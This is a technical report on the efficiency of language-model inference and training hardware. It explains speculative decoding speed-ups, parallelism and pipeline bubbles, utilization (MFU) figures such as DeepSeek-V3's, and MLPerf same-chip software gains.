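Suppose the full model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the draft model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The draft model proposes A too often, so the software keeps A only three times out of four. It always keeps B and C. The 20% of drafts it rejects are all A, and it replaces each with B, the only token the draft model proposes too rarely. A then appears 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, matching the full model's probabilities. In greedy decoding, where the full model always picks its most likely token,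 the software keeps a drafted token only if it matches that choice.

On real chips, rounding can still change individual outputs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested the method in vLLM and found that answer lengths varied. But lengths also varied without speculative decoding when only the batch size changed, averaging 737 tokens at batch size 1 and 674 at batch size 32. Chen and colleagues found no loss of quality with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which scored 47.0% on the coding test HumanEval with speculative decoding and 45.1% without it. Unlike low-precision training, speculative decoding has no increase in loss to weigh against its speed-up.

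### How many tokens each pass produces

If the software accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41 = 3.36 tokens. The time spent drafting reduces the gain. If one draft step takes a fraction c of the time of a full pass, then

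speed-up = tokens per pass ÷ (1 + k × c)

Liu and colleagues measured c at about 12.5% for a 1-billion-parameter draft model paired with a 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated 37.5% for a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model paired with one of 8 billion. With a = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Drafted tokens (k) | Tokens per pass | Speed-up if c = 12.5% | Speed-up if c = 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.31 |
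| 2 | 2.44 | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 2.16 | 1.08 |

A more accurate draft model can give a smaller speed-up. Leviathan and colleagues translated English into German with an 11-billion-parameter model on a Google TPU v4 chip. A draft model with 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 75% and made decoding 3.4 times as fast. One with 800 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 82% but made decoding only 1.7 times as fast, because each draft step took about five times as long.

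### Where the guesses come from

Draft models are easy to find when a developer has released several sizes of the same model, but a draft model needs its own weights and KV cache. In Liu and colleagues' tests, pairing the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a 0.6-billion-parameter version raised the total KV cache from 144 to 256 KiB per token.

A smaller alternative is to train an extra layer that uses the full model's own internal vectors. The first version of *EAGLE* (2024) takes the vector the full model produces just before choosing a token and predicts the next such vector. In *EAGLE-3*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead predict the next token directly and combine vectors from the full model's lower, middle and upper layers. They also train the layer on its own earlier outputs, because from the second drafted token onwards it has no vectors from the full model. With about eight times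 as much training data as the original, EAGLE-3 was about 1.4 times as fast as EAGLE-2. These layers add about 3 to 5% to the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Multi-token prediction (MTP) uses similar extra layers, but the developer trains them together with the model. Li and colleagues write that EAGLE inspired the MTP layers in DeepSeek-V3, which in turn influenced the design of EAGLE-3. According to *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), frontier models now ship with MTP layers, and developers can also convert existing models to draft this way.

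A model's published weights may not include all its multi-token prediction (MTP) layers. GLM-4.5-Air's developers released only the first, which they had trained mainly to predict one token ahead. Liu and colleagues had to reuse it for the second and third tokens, and acceptance fell from 92% for the first token to 68% for the second and 38% for the third. The speed-up on science questions was 1.3- to 1.8-fold.

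The simplest method, n-gram lookup, needs no training. It searches the prompt and the answer so far for an earlier occurrence of the most recent words and copies what followed as its draft. Drafting took less than 2% of the running time in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### Why code is easier to guess than open-ended text

The acceptance rate is the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token, so it is high when both models put most of their probability on the same token. Near the end of a standard line of code, such as a loop header, only one continuation is likely. In open-ended text, many words could come next, and the small model is less likely to match how the large model spreads its probability over them.

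Chen and colleagues measured a 2.46-fold speed-up for Chinchilla on HumanEval but only 1.92-fold on news summaries, with four drafted tokens and a batch size of 1. The times they report for the two models imply that each pass of the large model produced about 3.7 tokens for code and 2.8 for summaries, or acceptance rates of roughly 85% and 71%. They suggest that drafting works better on code because it contains many common sequences and often splits into shorter tokens. The coding test also used a lower sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Leviathan and colleagues also found higher acceptance at lower temperature in translation, with 75% for greedy decoding and 62% for ordinary sampling.

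Editing existing code is even more predictable, because most of the output repeats the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that n-gram lookup with five drafted tokens achieved up to twice the speed-up of EAGLE and EAGLE-3 when the overlap was high. Lookup also improved over long chains of reasoning, which reuse the same variables and phrases. The speed-up from trained layers such as EAGLE depends less on the task. In *Margins, Not Windows* (2026), EAGLE-3 sped up Llama 3.1 8B by 1.81 times on code (HumanEval) and 1.93 times on school mathematics.

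### Measured speed-ups

The largest gains come from serving one user at a time. *2x GH200 for LLM inference, Part 2*, a blog post, describes a test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a workstation with two GH200s. The author sent five requests, one after another, each with an 8,192-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer:

| Tokens drafted with MTP | Output tokens per second | Share of drafted tokens accepted |
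|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.9 | – |
| 1 | 152.7 | 90.8% |
| 2 | 179.9 | 81.9% |
| 3 | 193.0 | 71.1% |
| 4 | 162.1 | 47.9% |

With three drafted tokens, each pass produced about 3.1 tokens, but the speed-up was only 1.82-fold, so a pass took about 1.7 times as long as in ordinary decoding. With four, each pass produced about 2.9 tokens. Drafting one more token should not reduce the number accepted, so part of that drop may come from the software or the small sample. Another user who tried short, mixed prompts reported 63% acceptance with two drafted tokens, compared with 82% in this test.

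Most services handle many requests at once, and several papers from 2026 measured how this changes the speed-up. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a coding agent on programming-contest problems, and *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) covers two larger Qwen3 models, and *ChainFlow* (2026) proposes a drafting method that checks many alternative continuations at once.

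| Source | Model | Method | Speed-up with few requests | Speed-up with many requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, one H100, school mathematics | EAGLE | 1.73 (1 request) | 1.21 (128) |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, four H100s, chat | EAGLE | 1.96 (1) | 1.72 (32) |
| *Margins, Not Windows* | Llama 3.1 8B, coding | EAGLE-3 | 1.81 (1) | 1.04 (16) |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-14B, greedy decoding | EAGLE-3 | 1.21 (4) | 1.13 (64) |
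| *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* | Nemotron, shopping assistant | EAGLE-3, three tokens | 1.49 (1) | 1.25 (32) |
| *AgentSpec* | Qwen3-8B, coding agent | EAGLE-3 | Over 2.5 (1) | Below 1 (over 32) |
| *ChainFlow* | Qwen3.5-4B | Tree of 33 positions | 1.85 (1) | 0.45 (128) |

A value below 1 means speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding. The speed-up shrinks in every row, but the batch size at which it disappears varies widely, even among models of similar size.

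### Where it stops paying

Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the full model processes five tokens for every 3.36 it produces, so it does 1.49 times as much arithmetic per token, not counting the draft model's share. If an H100 had to read only the weights, ordinary decoding of the 70-billion-parameter model would become compute-bound at 295 users. Speculative decoding does five times as much arithmetic in each pass, so it would become compute-bound at 59 users. Its advantage would then shrink, disappearing at about 198 users. Above 295 users, it would produce a third fewer tokens than ordinary decoding.

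*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's continuing benchmark of inference software. On AMD's MI355X chip, multi-token prediction (MTP) raised throughput several-fold at the same interactivity, but it tended to make results worse at the high-throughput end, because large batches already keep the arithmetic units busy.

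Speculative decoding can raise throughput more at equal interactivity (tokens per second per user) than at a fixed batch size. A 2.24-fold speed-up would raise the H100's limit for the 70-billion-parameter model from 48 tokens per second per user to about 107. Without speculative decoding, an operator who promised 100 tokens per second would have to spread the model over more chips and serve small batches.

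Speculative decoding stays useful at larger batch sizes when conversations are long. For each user, reading a 3 GB cache takes 0.90 milliseconds and checking five tokens takes 0.35, so the chip stays memory-bound at any batch size, even with speculative decoding. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) also describes long contexts as memory-bound at large batch sizes. Its measurements are less consistent, because the speed-up fell with batch size for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick but rose for Llama 3.1 8B.

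Checking more guesses per pass brings the limit closer. Some methods draft a tree of alternative continuations instead of a single sequence. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, a tree of 21 tokens raised the speed-up for a single request from 1.65 times to 1.85 times. But the model accepted fewer than 10% of the drafted tokens, and at a batch size of 64 the tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every task. *ChainFlow*'s tree has the same problem, but EAGLE-3, which checks fewer positions, was faster than ordinary decoding at every batch size in the same test.

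Drafting also takes memory that could hold more requests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives this as one reason MTP's speed-up, which ranges from 1.25 to 2.11 times, is highest for a single request. In an early test of *EAGLE* on a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory, the largest batch fell from eight requests to seven.

The load at which speculative decoding stops helping also depends on the software and its settings. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) compares two inference programs running Qwen3.5-9B on one H100, with MTP drafting five tokens. In TensorRT-LLM, MTP cut the time per token for a single request from 6.65 to 2.18 milliseconds and still helped at every load tested. In vLLM, it reduced throughput above about 16 simultaneous requests. The model's developers suggest drafting two tokens in vLLM, so the longer draft may have contributed to the slowdown. In the PayPal test,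 drafting five tokens instead of three cut the gain at eight requests from 29% to 4%.

### How much better drafting could get

An ideal system would draft only as many tokens as the full model will accept, so it would waste no arithmetic checking rejected ones. Liu and colleagues simulated this for Llama 3.1 8B. For code editing with n-gram lookup at a batch size of 1, the speed-up would rise from about 2.1-fold to 2.75-fold. The gap between actual and ideal speed-ups generally widens in larger batches, where wasted arithmetic reduces speed more. If the software could also choose the better of EAGLE and n-gram lookup at every position, the speed-up could reach 4.9-fold.

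That figure assumes perfect foresight and ignores the overhead of switching between methods, so real systems will fall short of it. To set the draft length, *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* trains a predictor of how likely the model is to accept each further token, which lets the software stop drafting when another guess is not worth checking.

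## Utilization in full training runs, and the gains from better parallelism

Thousands of chips usually train a large model together, and they spend part of every step waiting for one another. Faster kernels do not recover that time. Waiting lowers the MFU of the whole training run, so MFU depends heavily on parallelism, the way engineers divide the work among chips.

### How chips share one model

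Training needs far more memory than one chip has. *Memory*, one of the worked analyses in the *DeepSeek-V3* series, counts 2 bytes per parameter for the BF16 weights, 4 for the gradients and 8 for the optimizer's numbers, which include the master copy of the weights. For DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters this makes 9.4 TB, the memory of 117 H100s. The chips must also store the activations that the backward pass will need. Developers therefore combine several kinds of parallelism:

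| Kind | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | Where they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A copy of the model, with its own share of the text | Gradients, once per step | At the end of the step |
| Tensor | A slice of every weight matrix | Partial results, in every layer | In every layer |
| Pipeline | A block of consecutive layers | Activations and gradients, between neighbouring blocks | At the start and end of the step |
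| Expert | A few of each layer's experts | Tokens, to and from their experts | Twice per layer, for the busiest chip |

Data parallelism saves no memory on its own. A refinement called ZeRO-1 divides the optimizer's state among the copies of the model. ZeRO-3 also divides the weights and gradients, but every chip must then collect the missing weights before computing a layer. According to *Memory*, DeepSeek-V3 would either run out of memory or become limited by communication under full ZeRO-3.

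Tensor parallelism sends the most data between GPUs, so engineers usually confine it to GPUs connected by NVLink. Splitting a layer into thinner slices also lowers the arithmetic intensity of each multiplication. The SemiAnalysis report *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes a test with GPT-3, whose token vectors contain 12,288 numbers. The test split each layer over four GPUs, although NVLink connects eight, because four slices of 3,072 numbers run more efficiently than eight of 1,536.

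Very long sequences may require splitting each sequence among chips, which is called context parallelism. Patel and Nishball report that MFU for Llama 3 405B fell from 41% to 38% when Meta extended the training sequences from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, because attention then needed extra communication between servers.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with 16-way pipeline parallelism, 64-way expert parallelism and ZeRO-1. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because the H800's NVLink is slow. Sixteen pipeline stages of 64 GPUs each use 1,024 GPUs, half of the cluster.

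Mixture-of-experts models are harder to parallelize efficiently than dense models. In a dense model, extra parameters bring extra arithmetic, so communication stays a similar share of each step as the model grows. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that extra experts need more GPUs to hold them but add no arithmetic per token, so communication takes a larger share of each step. A design that needs fewer FLOPs can therefore take more chip time. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares two mixture-of-experts designs trained on 64 GPUs. The design with fewer active parameters led for most of the run when compared by FLOPs, but the result changed when FLOPs were divided by MFU.

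### Filling the pipeline

A pipeline stage cannot start until the stage before it has passed on its results. The software therefore cuts each batch into micro-batches and sends them through one after another. Suppose there are four stages and eight micro-batches. The last stage is idle while the first micro-batch passes through the other three, and again at the end while the final gradients travel back. Each stage works for 8 time slots out of 11 and is idle for 27% of the step. Engineers call this idle time a bubble:

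idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (micro-batches + stages − 1)

The bubble shrinks with more micro-batches and grows with more stages. With 16 stages and eight micro-batches, each stage would be idle for 65% of the step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, gives 15 to 25% as a rough range for four stages.

Newer schedules use the bubble for computation. The backward pass computes an input gradient, which the previous stage is waiting for, and a weight gradient, which the optimizer doesn't need until the end of the step. A zero-bubble schedule delays computing the weight gradients until a stage would otherwise be idle.

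DeepSeek's DualPipe feeds micro-batches into both ends of the pipeline, so each chip has a forward chunk from one direction and a backward chunk from the other. It splits the chunks into four parts: computing attention, sending tokens to experts, doing the experts' arithmetic and collecting the results. It then schedules these parts so that one chunk calculates while the other communicates. This overlap matters for DeepSeek-V3 because its communication takes about as long as its arithmetic.

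The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives formulas for the bubble under three schedules. P is the number of stages, F and B are the times for a forward and a backward chunk, W is the time for the weight gradients, and F&B is the time for an overlapped pair. The last column assumes 16 stages. It also assumes that a chunk's forward arithmetic takes 1 unit of time and its backward arithmetic 2, half of it for weight gradients, and that communication takes as long as arithmetic unless DualPipe hides it:

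| Schedule | Bubble per step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (1F1B) | (P − 1)(F + B) | 90 |
| Zero-bubble (ZB1P) | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 60 |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 28 |

DualPipe needs two copies of the weights, but the extra memory is manageable when 64 GPUs share the experts. It also leaves some idle time, called a bubble. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports a training step of 19.93 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, of which overlapped forward and backward work took 13.95 seconds and the bubble took 2.06 seconds, or 10%. Without the bubble, DeepSeek's MFU would have been about 43% instead of 39%.

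### Less traffic, less memory

DeepSeek also reduced the traffic itself. Each H800 can send 200 GB/s to the other GPUs in its server over NVLink, but only 50 GB/s to other servers over InfiniBand. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 routed experts over eight servers, and each token goes to eight experts. Without a limit, a token could cross the slower network eight times, so DeepSeek's router chooses experts from at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink carries it to the right GPUs within that server.

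Moving the data still takes compute, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processors (15%) for it. Its engineers suggest that future hardware include a separate processor for this work.

Limited memory can also lower MFU. According to *Memory*, DeepSeek-V3's activations do not fit on the chips even after pipeline and expert parallelism. The software therefore recomputes some of them in the backward pass instead of storing them, which lowers MFU if the operations take a lot of compute. DeepSeek recomputed only normalization and the step that expands the compressed attention vectors, and stored the results of the experts' large matrix multiplications. It also stored many activations in FP8. *Memory* estimates that these measures leave about 18 GB of each GPU's 80 GB free for communication buffers and other temporary data.

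The choice of pipeline schedule affects how much recomputation is needed, because a schedule with a smaller bubble usually keeps more activations in memory. Engineers look for the combination that fits in the chip's memory and loses the least throughput.

### Failures and lost time

All the chips in a training run depend on one another, so one broken GPU can stop thousands. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* lists network disconnections, server crashes and memory errors, and notes that the chance of a failure rises in proportion to system size. Some errors go undetected by the hardware's checks and corrupt the model.

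To recover, the software reloads the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeats the work done since then:

time lost per failure = half the checkpoint interval + restart time

Suppose a cluster has one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 15 minutes to restart. Each interruption loses the run 30 minutes on average. With 2,048 GPUs, an interruption occurs about once a day and the run loses 2% of its time. With 16,384 GPUs, one occurs every three hours and the run loses 16%.

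A run's goodput is the share of its time that goes into lasting progress. Published MFU often leaves goodput out, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports MFU both with and without it. Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Its pre-training ran at 21% MFU in steady state and 18% including the warm-up after restarts, so restarts reduced its output by about a seventh.

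New hardware tends to lower utilization at first. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Blackwell GPUs by NVLink. They blamed immature software and the rack's copper NVLink connections, which were unreliable even after long testing and had faults that were hard to diagnose. They estimated that a GPU in the rack costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it has to train more than 1.6 times as fast, after accounting for downtime, to be cheaper.

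*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA laboratory trained a mixture-of-experts model on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The 711 hours of training it analyzes were split into 174 jobs, or about one every four hours. Some jobs were stopped for debugging, so the number of jobs does not measure the failure rate.

### Published utilization

Because developers measure MFU against different peaks, the last column of this table converts each figure into useful teraFLOP/s per chip. An asterisk marks historical figures, from before 2025:

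| Training run | Chips | Year | MFU | Format of the peak | Useful teraFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, benchmark* | 128 H100s | January 2024 | 34% | BF16 | 336 |
| The same, in FP8* | 128 H100s | January 2024 | 29.5% | FP8 | 584 |
| Llama 3 405B, Meta's own run* | 16,000 H100s | 2024 | 41% | BF16 | 405 |
| DeepSeek-V3* | 2,048 H800s | 2024 | 38.9% | BF16 | 385 |
| GPT-3 175B, benchmark* | 128 H100s | December 2024 | 54% | BF16 | 534 |
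| The same, in FP8* | 128 H100s | December 2024 | 39.5% | FP8 | 782 |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 576 to 2,304 H100s | 2025 | 54% | BF16 | 534 |
| The same, in FP8 | 576 to 2,304 H100s | 2025 | 43% | FP8 | 851 |
| Llama 3 70B, benchmark | 2,048 H100s | 2025 | 53.7% | BF16 | 531 |
| The same, in FP8 | 2,048 H100s | 2025 | 35.5% | FP8 | 703 |
| 608 research jobs at NVIDIA, average | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 2025 | 25.1% | BF16 | 248 |
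| Beam, steady state | B300s | 2026 | 21% | BF16 | 472 |

The benchmark figures and Meta's come from Patel and Nishball, the average across 608 jobs comes from Pedersen and colleagues, and the developers reported the rest.

For Llama 3 405B, FP8 lowers MFU from 54% to 43% but raises the useful rate by 59%.

Beam's figure suggests that training throughput does not automatically rise in proportion to a newer chip's peak. Reflection counted six FLOPs per active parameter for each token, and by the same count DeepSeek-V3 ran at 342 teraFLOP/s per H800. The peak Reflection used for the B300 in a power-saving mode, 2,250 teraFLOP/s, is 2.3 times the H800's, but each B300 did only 1.4 times as much useful arithmetic. The two models and clusters differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause.

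Power is one reason even the best runs stay well below 100% utilization. Pedersen and colleagues ran a large BF16 multiplication continuously on an H100, and its clock averaged 1,352 MHz. NVIDIA calculates peak throughput at 1,830 MHz, so at the measured clock speed, matrix units that were busy in every cycle would have reached only 74% of peak.

### What a year of NVIDIA software added

The two GPT-3 tests come closest in the table to a controlled experiment, because Patel and Nishball compared successive versions of NVIDIA's training software on the same model and number of H100s. Between January and December 2024, throughput rose by 57% in BF16 and 34% in FP8. They credit new matrix kernels and communication routines that occupy fewer of the GPU's processors, among other changes, but do not measure how much each contributed. In FP8, their estimated cost of training on a million tokens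 fell from 72 to 54 cents.

The gains were smaller for software that was already mature. Llama 3 8B, which needs little communication between chips, trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than in November 2024.

Utilization changed little as the clusters grew. For Llama 3 405B, it was about the same on 576 and 2,304 H100s. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 54.5% on 64 GPUs to 53.7% on 2,048 in BF16, and from 38.1% to 35.5% in FP8. These tests increased the batch in proportion to the number of chips, which is easier than dividing a fixed amount of work among more chips.

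Such figures are close to a best case, because NVIDIA's benchmarking team wrote the scripts and ran them on NVIDIA's own cluster. Meta used a similar kind of parallelism on 16,000 H100s and reported 41% MFU, a quarter below the benchmark's 54%. Its cluster was about seven times as large and its software was older, but the benchmark cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap. The network also affects MFU. Patel and Nishball found that one of Google Cloud's older H100 services ran 10% below the average MFU for models the size of Llama 70B, and 15 to 20% below it for mixture-of-experts models.

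### DeepSeek-V3: 20% or 37%?

Two published estimates of DeepSeek-V3's utilization differ by almost a factor of two. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) puts training runs like DeepSeek-V3's at about 20%. It summarizes an essay in which Dan Fu, a vice president at the company, argues that current chips have much unused capacity. *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, from the blog Baobao Algorithm Notes, gives 36.2%, corrected from 37.2%, with an upper bound of 39.0%.

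The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains the numbers needed to check them. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million H800-hours. (The better-known total of 2.788 million hours also includes training on longer texts and post-training.) At six FLOPs per parameter for each token:

FLOPs required = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴

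BF16 peak = 2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion = 9.48 × 10²⁴

MFU = 3.29 ÷ 9.48 = 35%

Against the FP8 peak, the MFU of the same run is 17%.

The rule of six FLOPs per parameter leaves out the multiplications between queries, keys and values, which use no stored weights. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* includes them and gives about 250 billion FLOPs per token instead of 222 billion. DeepSeek's own figures also depend on whether the count covers the whole attention matrix or only the half that causal attention uses:

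| What the count includes | FLOPs per token | Against the BF16 peak | Against the FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 222 billion | 35% | 17% |
| Plus the causal half of attention | 250 billion | 39% | 19% |
| Plus the whole attention matrix | 280 billion | 44% | 22% |

DeepSeek published utilization figures of 38.94% and 43.73%, both calculated against the BF16 peak, which Baobao Algorithm Notes also used. Together AI does not state its peak or show its calculation, but the FP8 peak would give its figure of 20%. The choice of peak therefore probably explains most of the disagreement.

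Neither denominator matches the run exactly, because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8 but kept attention in BF16. Pedersen and colleagues propose an effective peak for such mixtures, which asks how long the chips would need if they did each part at the peak for its own format:

effective peak = total FLOPs ÷ sum of (FLOPs in each format ÷ peak of that format)

If about 12% of DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic was in BF16, each chip's effective peak was about 1,770 teraFLOP/s and the run's MFU was about 22%. This MFU better reflects how much of the chips' capacity went unused, because DeepSeek used the H800's FP8 units. The MFU calculated from the BF16 peak is more useful for comparing the run with older ones. How much of the unused capacity software could recover depends on the roofline for the whole run.

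The total GPU-hours in DeepSeek's report equal exactly 14.8 trillion tokens times the report's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. The steady throughput in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 272.8 billion tokens a day, implies the same rate. DeepSeek may therefore have calculated the total from a throughput rate instead of adding up the hours the cluster was running. If so, 39% is the MFU while the run was working and leaves out interruptions. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state, but it doesn't publish a goodput figure.

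### Checking a reported MFU

A full training run includes all the overheads that a kernel benchmark leaves out, such as communication, pipeline bubbles, format conversions and slow chips. It rarely shows how much each technique contributed, because developers don't repeat a frontier run with one technique removed. DeepSeek, for example, has not published a full run without DualPipe. Baobao Algorithm Notes estimates that MFU rose by about 60% between DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 and credits engineering improvements, but DeepSeek also adopted FP8 between the two. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* includes one controlled comparison, in which throughput differed by only 0.1% between two network layouts running the same model.

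Developers also calculate their own MFU, and they can get it wrong. Pedersen and colleagues compared reported figures with GPU counters that record how often the matrix units are active. One mixture-of-experts job on 288 H100s had a reported MFU of 54.27%, which put it among the highest in NVIDIA's fleet, but the counters implied 25.58%. The software had calculated the MFU as if the experts' vectors were four times their actual length. After NVIDIA corrected the count, the job's MFU was 18.45%.

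MFU can also change without a change in speed. During the 6,144-GPU run, the laboratory sometimes switched from a mixture of BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 to BF16 alone for debugging. Useful arithmetic per second stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because the peak it is measured against was lower. This was not a planned experiment, but it suggests that the shorter formats added little speed to this run.

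Most training jobs probably run well below the published utilization figures, which tend to come from carefully tuned systems. In a two-week review of several large NVIDIA clusters, training MFU averaged about 20%, though only about a fifth of the workloads reported it. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35 to 50% as healthy. Some remedies are simple. A robotics team training on 256 H100s had left on a debugging option that made the processors check every exchange between GPUs. Turning it off raised the activity of the matrix units 2.5-fold.

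## MLPerf results on the same chip over its lifetime

MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, repeats tasks in successive rounds, and companies can resubmit a chip with newer software. Its results therefore give a better idea than a single training run of how much software can speed up the same chip. They are the closest thing to a public record of one chip's speed over several years, although most entries come from companies that sell the chips or rent them out.

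### How a round works

MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and universities, runs the MLPerf benchmarks and publishes results for a training suite and an inference suite, each about twice a year. A training test fixes the model, the data and a quality target, and the score is how many minutes a system takes to reach the target. An inference test fixes the model, the questions and a minimum accuracy, and the score is usually the number of tokens or answers per second.

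MLPerf tests language models in several inference scenarios. In the offline scenario, the system receives all the questions at once and can answer them in whatever order is most efficient. In the server scenario, questions arrive over time, and the system must start each answer promptly and maintain a minimum speed for every user. An interactive scenario sets stricter limits.

Most published comparisons use the closed division, in which every entrant runs the same model. Entrants still choose their own kernels, number formats, batch sizes and division of work among chips, and tune them for the test. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the inference suite as open-source, reproducible and neutral between chip designs.

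The training tests cover only a small part of a real training run. To keep costs down, MLCommons (2026) chose a "representative sliver" of training for its test with the small open model GPT-OSS 20B. In June 2026, 8,192 GB300s finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in about two minutes, or 276 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek's own run took 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s. At NVIDIA's reported speed of 6,338 tokens per second per GPU for this model, the test processes at most about 6 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues' rankings of 4-bit recipes settled only after more than 150 billion tokens. The quality target can therefore detect a number format that quickly breaks training, but not a loss gap that appears later. The test is also too short to show how much failures and restarts would slow a full run.

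### Same-chip gains by round

Each comparison in the table holds the chip fixed. The last column shows what each gain would be over a year at the same rate.

| Chip | Task | Period | Gain | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Best of eight training tasks, 8 GPUs | July 2020 to November 2022 | Up to 2.5-fold | 1.5 |
| H100 | Best inference task | September 2022 to April 2023 | Up to 1.54 | 2.1 |
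| H100 | GPT-3 175B training, 512 GPUs | 2023 to 2024 | 1.27 | 1.3 |
| GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B training | June to November 2025 | About 1.35 per GPU | 2.1 |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 inference, server | September 2025 to April 2026 | 2.77 | 5.7 |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 inference, offline | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.68 | 2.4 |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B inference, server | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.52 | 2.1 |
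| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B inference, offline | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.21 | 1.4 |
| Probably GB300 | Best inference task | April to September 2026 | Up to 1.6 | 2.8 |
| GB300 | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning, 512 GPUs | November 2025 to June 2026 | None | 1.0 |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 training, 8,192 GPUs | June to November 2026 | 1.32 | 2.0 |

The A100 figure comes from NVIDIA's *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI*. MLCommons had since raised the accuracy requirements, so NVIDIA adjusted some earlier results to make them comparable. MLCommons also added some of the eight tasks after the A100's debut, so their gains cover a shorter period. NVIDIA has separately claimed a sixfold gain for the A100 since July 2020. Its own eight-GPU entries improved only 2.5-fold, so the sixfold figure probably includes something besides better software on the same chips, such as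 bigger clusters.

Fierce Network, a trade publication, reported the H100's gain on GPT-3, and NVIDIA published the four GB300 inference comparisons. The "up to 1.6" figure comes from a recent version of NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, which attributes the gain to software but does not name the chip or the test.

A 2.77-fold gain in under seven months compounds to 5.7-fold in a year only if engineers keep improving throughput at the same rate, so yearly rates calculated from short periods are not forecasts. The A100's gain of about 1.5-fold a year covers more than two years, so it better indicates the rate a chip can sustain on its most improved task.

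Other companies have gained from software too. *MLPerf Training v6.1*, an article in the German hardware magazine Hardwareluxx, reports that AMD raised its training results by about 20% on the same hardware between June and November 2026, while NVIDIA gained 20 to 85% depending on the task. The magazine's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports inference gains of up to 36% for Intel between April and September 2026.

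### More chips, new tasks and new rules

Headline training results usually give the shortest time on any number of GPUs, so they combine software gains with gains from using more GPUs. An earlier version of NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reported a 2.7-fold gain for Blackwell on Llama 3.1 405B in November 2025, from twice as many GPUs and from training in NVFP4. Dividing by two leaves a gain of about 1.35-fold per GPU, close to the 1.44-fold speed-up from NVFP4 in NVIDIA's separate test of the same model on GB200s.

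The next record for this model shows no software gain. NVIDIA had taken 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs, and in June 2026 the best time was 7.07 minutes on 8,192. The time fell by 29%, but the GPU-hours rose from about 853 to 965. Any software improvement was smaller than the efficiency lost by spreading the work over more chips.

Fierce Network reports that NVIDIA's GPT-3 training on H100s was 3.2 times as fast in 2024 as in 2023, after the number of GPUs increased 3.24-fold, from 3,584 to 11,616. On 512 GPUs, new software had made training 27% faster. If each GPU in the larger cluster had kept that gain, the run would have been 4.1 times as fast as in 2023. The software gain made up for the efficiency lost in scaling, so it is not visible in the 3.2-fold speedup.

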